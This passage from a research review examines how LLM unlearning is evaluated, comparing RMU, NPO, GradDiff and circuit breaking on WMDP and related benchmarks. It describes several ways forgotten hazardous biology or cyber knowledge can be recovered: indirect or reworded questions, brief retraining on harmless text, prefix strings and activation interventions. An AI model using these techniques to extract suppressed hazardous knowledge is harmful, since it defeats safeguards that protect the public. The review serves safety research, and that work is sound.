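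Rewording the questions lowers an ordinary Zephyr's score by about 1 point, so if it raises or lowers an unlearned model's score by 10 points, the unlearning is probably responsible. This benchmark doesn't include translation or example prompting, so it can't supply a baseline for those. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, which introduced SUITE, provides a baseline for every form of its questions by running its original models on them.

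### Harmless questions that contain forbidden words

Researchers can also change questions that the model should still answer. Thaker and colleagues put a virus name among the options of harmless MMLU questions. The unlearned model lost 27 points on MMLU overall, but the original Zephyr lost 12, so RMU accounts for only about 15 of the 27. On college biology, RMU accounts for about 18 of the 20 points that the unlearned model lost.

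A likely reason for RMU's share of the loss is that a single virus name makes the whole question resemble the forget text, so RMU disrupts the model there too. The model then does worse on questions in subjects such as chemistry, where Thaker and colleagues found a drop similar to the one in college biology.

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) extended this test in a benchmark called BLUR. They extracted a list of common technical terms from the WMDP forget text and replaced a random wrong option in each MMLU question with a random term from the list. They also tested methods other than RMU.

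| Method | MMLU accuracy, original options | After the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 57.8% | 58.5% |
| NPO | 57.5% | 56.8% |
| NPO with an extra retain loss | 57.6% | 59.5% |
| SCRUB | 59.6% | 60.2% |
| RMU | 61.0% | 49.7% |

RMU lost about 11 points, while the other methods lost almost nothing. Hu and colleagues suggest that the other methods had made the forbidden terms less probable, which would make a wrong option containing one easier to reject. The weakness therefore seems specific to RMU's way of unlearning. But Hu and colleagues give no score for the original Zephyr. If it lost as much in this test as in Thaker and colleagues' test, RMU's fall would not be unusual, and the surprising result would be that the other methods lost so little.

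BLUR also puts two questions into one prompt, one the model should refuse or fail and one it should answer. Thaker and colleagues had tried this on TOFU's invented authors, and BLUR extends it to WMDP and two other benchmarks. One of its harmless pairs asks what Harry Potter sees in a magic mirror and what a kingdom in another series of novels is called. A model that has forgotten only Harry Potter should still name the kingdom.

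Hu and colleagues turned WMDP's biology and chemistry questions into open questions and paired each one with a college-level question on a harmless subject such as astronomy or sociology. They scored each answer to the harmless question by its overlap with the original model's answer. The overlap is the length of the longest series of words that appear in both answers in the same order, divided by the length of the original answer. They tested five unlearning methods, not including RMU. The overlap was 19% to 33% when they asked the harmless question alone, and 3% to 10% when they asked it as part of a pair.

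Some of this apparently severe damage may come from the measure. The original model also changes its wording when a question is paired with another. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, Zephyr states Euler's theorem in number theory quite differently when asked about it in a pair than when asked about it alone. The original Zephyr might therefore score poorly against its own answer to the question asked alone, but the benchmark doesn't include that score. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic measures are far from perfect for paired questions. The overlap scores for harmless questions asked alone are also low, which suggests that the five methods had already damaged the models' ordinary answers.

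Some real questions belong to both the "forget" and "retain" sets even without pairing. Someone might ask whether a medicine is suitable for migraines when its active ingredient is also a dangerous poison. It isn't obvious how a well-unlearned model should reply, and a benchmark that puts every question in one set or the other doesn't address this.

### Indirect questions

Forbidden words can make a model trained with RMU fail a harmless question, so the model might answer a forbidden question that leaves those words out. Indirect questions test this. SUITE represents one of its topics, the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, with 25 facts. One direct question is how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart. In the reversed version, the model is given the 73 seconds and must name the shuttle. The indirect version leaves out the shuttle's name, and the question is how many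 seconds into the flight the disaster of January 1986 happened.

Each question comes in 15 versions, ten paraphrases and five fill-ins, and a fact counts as forgotten only if no version draws it out. The next table shows results from *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* for Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, after training on direct questions only. GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. JensUn++, which the benchmark's own developers propose, trains the model to refuse politely.

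| Method | Facts still known, direct questions | Direct or indirect | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92% | 92% | 100% |
| GradDiff | 0% | 12% | 8% |
| NPO | 16% | 28% | 92% |
| RMU | 4% | 80% | 100% |
| JensUn++ | 0% | 0% | 4% |

RMU appeared to have removed 24 of the 25 facts on the direct questions alone, but the model still knew 20 of them when the indirect questions were added. The original model's score of 92% shows that it knew most of the facts before unlearning and that the strict scoring rule hadn't counted lucky guesses as knowledge.

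The reversed questions are weaker evidence. The United States has lost two space shuttles in flight, Challenger and Columbia, so a model asked which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds can guess between two names in 15 attempts. It might name Challenger even if it has not retained the 73-second figure. The indirect questions don't have this problem, because the model has to supply the number itself.

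Training on a fuller set of questions, including reversed ones, helped the other methods a great deal. The share of facts that NPO left recoverable by reversed questions fell from 92% to zero. That drop is partly expected, since the models had now trained on reversed questions, but the share recoverable by direct or indirect questions, which include a type NPO never trained on, also fell from 28% to 12%. RMU hardly improved, still leaving 68% of the facts recoverable by direct or indirect questions and 96% by reversed ones.

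The RMU model also failed harmless questions that included the shuttle's name. When asked which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger", it repeated the word "Answer" over and over. Together with the virus-name results, this suggests that the model reacts to particular words more than to the facts behind them. Direct questions nearly always contain those words, so a low score on such questions doesn't show which of the two the model is reacting to.

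That seems to conflict with Doshi and Stickland's finding that Llama with RMU did not score usefully on any altered WMDP question. The difference may be due to the subjects, since Li and colleagues designed RMU to train on long documents about a whole field, and here it trained on questions about a single event. It is easy to refer to the Challenger disaster without naming it, but hard to ask an expert biology question without biological vocabulary, so a reworded WMDP question probably still contains many words that trigger RMU's effect. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

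Other recent benchmarks find the same weakness. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) has three language models write nine paraphrases of each test question, and reports that some paraphrases get a right answer when the original question did not. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) builds questions that combine several facts. Some combinations leak considerably more forgotten knowledge than direct questions do, and more than simple chains, in which each answer leads to the next. The paper argues that a forgotten fact remains connected to others the model still has, so a question can reach it by several routes.

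Indirect questions need a control too, because they are harder than direct ones for any model. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tests six ordinary models on MMLU questions in their original form, in paraphrase, and in a version that describes the key people or things by a property or event instead of naming them. It treats a fall in accuracy as a sign that a model had relied on familiar wording. That inference is weak for the indirect version, since the model also has to work out who or what the question is about. This added difficulty can make unlearning look more effective than it is, because a model that fails an indirect question may have failed to identify the subject rather than forgotten the fact. Only the model's score on the same question before unlearning can show which is likelier.

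Indirect questions would be harder to write for WMDP's subjects than for a shuttle disaster. They often require the model to combine several pieces of knowledge, and in hazardous biology the combination may be more sensitive than any of the pieces. Li and colleagues had already withheld 122 direct questions that revealed too much, so a good set of indirect ones would probably have to stay private as well.

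## Comparisons with models that never learned the material, and retraining tests

Most tests with reworded questions don't include the score of a model that never learned the hazardous material. That score is the right target for unlearning.

### The reference model

A position paper, *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026), builds its definition of success on this comparison. Let D be all the text a model trained on and F the part it should forget. The reference model is

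M* = Train(D \ F)

which is a model trained from scratch in the same way on everything except F. If the unlearned model can do something that M* can't, the forget text still influences it. If M* can do something, unlearning should leave that ability alone. The position paper has no quarrel with forget-question accuracy as a measurement, but objects to using it without a reference.

Developers rarely have a reference model, because training one takes as much computing as training the original. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, calls such training infeasible for modern language models. To train one, developers would also have to find F among hundreds of millions of unlabelled documents.

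Even a reference model gives only an approximate target. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) trains reference models on only the retain data and warns against treating them as a gold standard. The retain data may overlap with the forget data, just as gardening books can teach a model about bees without a beekeeping manual. A different training recipe could also produce an equally valid reference with a different score.

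### What models trained on filtered text score

O'Brien and colleagues came closest to building a reference for WMDP. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model trained on all the text, and the others on text without most of the documents related to biological threats. The computing contract for all the runs cost $476,000, and the models were still weaker than other open models of their size.

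The strong filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a list of 6,178 scientific terms, which removed 8.4% of documents in the main training stage. The weak filter was the same in that stage, but in a shorter final stage it used a classifier to restore flagged documents that looked harmless. The table shows model accuracy on the full WMDP biology set, on the cleaned set without giveaway options, and on the fill-in version.

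| Training text | Full set (1,273 questions) | Cleaned set (868) | Fill-in (1,076) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 34.7% | 24.4% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 33.9% | 26.8% |

The filtered models scored near chance only on the fill-in version. On the full set they scored about 40%. Corrected for guessing, that would mean they knew a fifth of the answers, but clues in the options may explain much of the score above chance.

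RMU lowered Zephyr's score on the same questions to 31.2%, although Zephyr started as the stronger model. A Zephyr that had never seen the material would probably score at least 40%, so lack of knowledge alone probably does not explain a score this close to chance.

The 40% floor is approximate. The term list caught 98% of the hazardous papers in a test, but hazardous material in other forms, such as lecture notes or news, may have slipped through and raised the filtered models' scores. About half of the documents the list flagged in the test were harmless, so the models missed some ordinary biology and may have scored lower as a result. O'Brien and colleagues built the list and the classifier mainly from WMDP's own biology forget corpus, so their reference adopts the benchmark's definition of hazardous knowledge, and a different definition would give a different floor.

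They checked whether the filtered models did badly only because filtering had removed practice with multiple-choice questions. They trained the unfiltered model and a filtered one further on nearly 100,000 such questions about other subjects. Both models gained about 2 points on the cleaned set, so the gap between them remained.

### Filtered models compared with unlearned ones

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking instead of RMU. Circuit breaking also works on a model's activations, training the model to turn them away from their original direction when it processes hazardous text. The circuit-breaking models scored lower than the filtered ones on the cleaned multiple-choice set but higher on the fill-in version. A developer who looked only at multiple-choice accuracy would conclude that the circuit-breaking models knew less of the hazardous material than the filtered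 models did.

O'Brien and colleagues further trained filtered models and circuit-breaking models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The circuit-breaking models must still have had the knowledge, because the same text did not teach the filtered models the answers.

In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an AI model, to write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. They then asked the models each question with and without its abstract, which contained the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract, but filtered models with circuit breaking added often failed even then. Someone who has never read about bees can still find how many eyes they have in a paragraph that states it, so a model that can't do this has lost more than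 the fact. A developer worried about misuse may want that failure, but it is not evidence of missing knowledge. Running the same test on RMU models would show whether their near-chance scores have the same cause.

O'Brien and colleagues also trained the models on biothreat-related text to see how quickly they would learn the material. The filtered models resisted learning it for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as the models with circuit breaking. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) later found a smaller advantage for filtering out whole documents. It tested models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how much text they needed to recover the performance of an unfiltered model. At the largest size, models trained without the flagged documents needed 1.5 times as much text as RMU models, and models trained without the individual flagged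 tokens needed 13 times as much. The gap between RMU and filtering grew with model size. The RMU models' error also fell steeply almost as soon as retraining began, while the filtered models improved gradually, as one would expect if the RMU models were recovering hidden knowledge and the filtered models were learning the material for the first time.

Developers of the most capable models have supplied little to serve as a reference. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that they increasingly filter their pretraining text, and identifies getting good labels at scale as the main obstacle. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the developers who had mentioned such filtering by 2025 did not say precisely what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result.

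### Training on some facts to recover others

Without a reference model, researchers can look for hidden knowledge by training the unlearned model a little further. Suppose a model has learned 100 facts about the history of beekeeping, and it fails questions on all of them after unlearning. A researcher then trains it on 80 of the facts. If it can now answer questions about the other 20, and the 80 give no clue to them, the model must have kept those 20 through unlearning.

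Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, turned this idea into a standard test. They first define removal. Take a question such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, let Y be the answer and θ the model's weights after training, and let U be the unlearning method. The method has removed the answer only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

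where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In words, the unlearned weights should look the same whichever year was true. The definition suits only facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge.

Researchers can't compute I directly, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by the test with two groups of facts. Both groups go through unlearning. The model then trains on one group, T, and answers questions about the other, V. They used four collections of facts:

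- the years of major events in the twentieth century
- MMLU questions, grouped into broad categories that share little information
- 785 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity
- invented people with random birth years, which the models had to learn first

For the WMDP collection, the researchers started with 3,260 questions and removed near-duplicates and questions that test a skill, such as working out what a program prints. Their filter was strict, and they say most of the questions it dropped were not really duplicates. They divided each collection into five parts of 157 questions, trained on four and tested on the fifth, then repeated the test with a different part held out.

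The models unlearned the facts as ordinary sentences, then were retrained and tested on them with multiple-choice questions. Most experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: RMU, GradDiff and training on wrong answers.

Deeb and Roger measure success by a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same retraining. For facts learned in pretraining, including the WMDP ones, the rate was at least 88% for every method when unlearning reduced accuracy on retain questions by no more than 5%. Even RMU settings strong enough to reduce retain accuracy to 25% left most of the forgotten historical dates recoverable. Retraining also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the RMU version of Zephyr that Li and colleagues released.

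The 88% overstates the share of knowledge recovered because the ratio doesn't allow for guessing. If the original model scores 70%, a model that knows nothing would score 25% by guessing, which gives a recovery rate of 36%. A recovery rate of 88% means a score of 61.6%, or about 81% of the original's knowledge after correcting for guessing, which is still most of it. Deeb and Roger also tried several training settings and reported the one that scored best on V. This biases the result upward, just as picking the lowest WMDP score biases it downward. They did the same for the original model, which should cancel part of the effect in the ratio.

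As their strongest safeguard against a false result, they took a model that had never learned the invented birthdays, trained it on T, and tested it on V. Its best accuracy was 31.2%, close to guessing, so the facts in T carry almost no information about those in V.

The birthdays also gave the weakest recovery. The recovery rate was under 35% for GradDiff and for training on wrong answers, but it stayed high for RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does, which would make them easier to unlearn. If so, benchmarks like TOFU, which first teach a model invented facts, make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for hazardous biology.

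An error in an earlier draft shows how sensitive such a test is. The first version of the birthday collection accidentally gave a few names more than one birthday, and with that version, retraining recovered the facts. Removing the duplicates, after a reviewer's question, eliminated most of the recovery for GradDiff and for training on wrong answers.

They also built a model that certainly kept its knowledge. They taught it the birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then ran unlearning on only the second half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on T raised it to 83%. The test can therefore detect hidden facts. It might still miss them if a method hid each fact in a separate place, because retraining on T would then not reveal V.

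Other results disagree about how closely the retraining text must match the forgotten subject. Doshi and Stickland recovered WMDP accuracy with general web text. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) studied methods related to RMU and found that a small number of relevant examples restored the knowledge completely, but irrelevant ones did not. It also found that training aimed at biology could bring back cybersecurity knowledge. Fan and colleagues found that retraining on the forgotten subject can affect the same unlearned model very differently from retraining on other subjects.

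### When the test itself supplies the answers

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), Feng, Xu and colleagues dispute much of the evidence that unlearning fails. They argue that some tests add new information to the model, that results depend on the format of the data, and that retraining can improve scores through patterns in the questions. Any of these could make successful unlearning look like failure.

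To test for patterns, they wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. They then trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions. Its accuracy on questions it had not seen rose significantly, though it could not have known anything about these authors. If Phi-1.5 had been an unlearned model, a researcher would have read the rise as recovered knowledge. Easley and Farquhar found that a model could guess many TOFU answers from the options, so training on such questions may teach a model to look for the same clues in new ones.

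Feng and colleagues also found the opposite error, where retraining in the wrong format could lead a researcher to conclude that a method removed knowledge it had only hidden. They unlearned WMDP biology in two ways, using NPO on multiple-choice questions and RMU on articles, then retrained each model on harmless biology in both formats. The models generally needed fewer examples to recover when the retraining format matched the unlearning format.

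They extend the argument to tests that search for a string of text to put before each question. They estimate that storing enough answers to reach 55% accuracy on about 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430 bits, and the strings in one earlier study could hold about 1,500. That estimate is too high, because guessing gets a quarter of the answers right. By the standard formula for the information needed to reach a given accuracy, about 400 bits would be enough. Although the strings had room for the answers, the search in that study used fewer than ten questions, so it could have picked up the other answers only from a model that knew them.

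Feng and colleagues showed that this can happen by training a small Llama model on the WMDP biology questions until it had memorised them, then using that model to search for a string. Putting the string before the questions raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that the string carried knowledge into the model. The string may also have made the model better at using clues in the options, which is an easier way to gain 14 points and would mislead a researcher just as badly.

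The scoring result is the most directly relevant to WMDP. With the string in place, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when graded on its most probable letter and 26.3% when graded on the text of its answer. After retraining, letter scores returned to about the original model's level, but text scores did not, especially for models unlearned with NPO.

Part of that gap is not caused by unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, with no unlearning, scored 72.4% on the full biology set by letter and 46.3% on the fill-in version, which is scored by text. A text score of 26.3% is therefore weaker evidence of removal than it looks beside a letter score of 53.9%, and researchers need to compare it with the original model's text score.

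The answer format can also change which method looks better. In another test, Feng and colleagues measured the least extra text needed to get a right answer from the original Zephyr and from versions unlearned with RMU and NPO. Both methods helped slightly when the models chose among four letters. When the models had to write the answer out, RMU made right answers harder to get and NPO made them easier to get.

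Their objections don't apply equally to every recovery. They cite earlier work in which a handful of harmless examples raised an RMU model's WMDP biology accuracy from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the 64.4% it scored before unlearning. They accept this as a sign of weak unlearning, because a few examples can't teach hundreds of facts.

### How many recovered answers are genuine

A 2026 forum study tested six unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B by training them on school mathematics problems, which contain no virology. Before unlearning, the model scored 73.2% on WMDP biology. The table shows results for three of the six versions, and the other three gained between 5 and 24 points.

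| Method | WMDP biology before | After mathematics training | MMLU before | After mathematics training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 69.5% | 62.5% | 59.2% |
| NPO | 26.8% | 49.3% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| GradDiff | 26.4% | 54.1% | 24.9% | 54.7% |

These three rises have different explanations. The RMU model regained almost all its lost accuracy while its general ability fell slightly, so it had probably kept the knowledge. The GradDiff model had scored at chance on MMLU, and the mathematics training restored its general ability, so its WMDP score before retraining showed little except that the model was broken. The NPO model wrote incoherent text in response to every question, so its higher score may only mean that the probabilities of the four answer letters had shifted.

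*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found a similar repair in a version of Zephyr that gradient ascent had severely damaged, but three damaged versions of Llama 3.1 8B recovered at most about 1 point. Low recovery in such models doesn't show that the knowledge was removed, because they can't use any knowledge that remains.

The forum study also tested an intervention that altered the models' activations instead of retraining them. It raised the RMU model's score from 28.0% to 53.9%. The author read the text behind a sample of changed answers and judged 40% of the RMU model's recovered answers genuine, meaning that the reasoning supported the chosen option, compared with 47% for a variant of RMU. In the rest, the model picked the right letter but wrote something that didn't support it or contradicted it. A smaller check after the mathematics training showed a similar pattern.

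A benchmark that scores only the chosen letter would count all of these as recovered knowledge, but the 40% should not be measured against 100%. If a model that scores 53.9% guesses whenever it doesn't know, lucky guesses would make up nearly 30% of its right answers. The author also checked answers that were right both before and after the intervention, and judged only 63% of them genuine for RMU and 60% for the variant. Unlearning evidently left the models writing confused explanations even for answers they never lost. The original Llama contradicted itself on about 7% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% of the unlearned models' unchanged answers.

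The published percentages are consistent with samples of about 30 answers each. At that size, the difference between 40% and 63% is less than two standard errors. The study therefore gives good reason to read recovered answers in full, but only a rough estimate of how many are false.

### Designs that survive the objections

A retraining test answers most of these objections if it includes a model that never learned the material and puts it through the same retraining. *UNO* (2025), a study of image generators, does this by removing a class of images and comparing the unlearned generator with one trained without that class. After the same short retraining on the forgotten class, the quantity of interest is

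p_unlearned − p_reference

where each p is the share of generated images that belong to the class. Retraining adds the same information to both models, so only the difference can indicate knowledge that unlearning left behind. With handwritten digits, every unlearned model produced less of the forgotten class than the reference. With photographs of faces, every unlearned model produced more. Without the reference, a researcher would have had no way to tell how much of the recovery was new learning.

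O'Brien and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment meets the same standard for hazardous biology, and its retraining text was also harmless. It is the clearest evidence that a method working on activations hid knowledge, although the method was circuit breaking, not RMU.

Deeb and Roger's control for the birthdays answers the objection about added information. Their historical-date questions are also unlikely to contain clues, since the options are four plausible years and none is suspiciously long or detailed. The WMDP part is less secure, because training on 628 questions from the benchmark might teach a model how its writers phrase right answers. Running the same test on one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models would measure that effect. If the filtered model stayed near 40% while the unlearned one returned to its original score, clues could not explain the recovery.

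Researchers using any of these designs should also report MMLU scores before and after retraining, to detect general repair. They should score answers by letter, by text and in the model's own words, and include the original model's score in each format. Feng and colleagues recommend reporting results across formats. They also want researchers to state how much information a test could have added to the model, although they admit their own ways of measuring this are rough.

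Measures of how quickly a model relearns are harder to defend, because two models with the same knowledge can relearn at very different speeds. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) compared a model trained on filtered text with one trained on unfiltered text. After the same amount of retraining, the filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on the training questions and the unfiltered one 68.9%. Rescaling some of the filtered model's weights, with no new data, raised its accuracy to 69.3%. The unfiltered model could also be made to relearn more slowly than the filtered one without changing its answers.

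*DETER* (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge and combined filtering with active suppression of the subject during pretraining. The resulting models resisted retraining more than twice as well as models with filtering alone or RMU. Some of that advantage may come from suppression catching material that the filter missed. But if a model can resist relearning better than one that hardly saw the subject, slow relearning can't show how much a model has forgotten.
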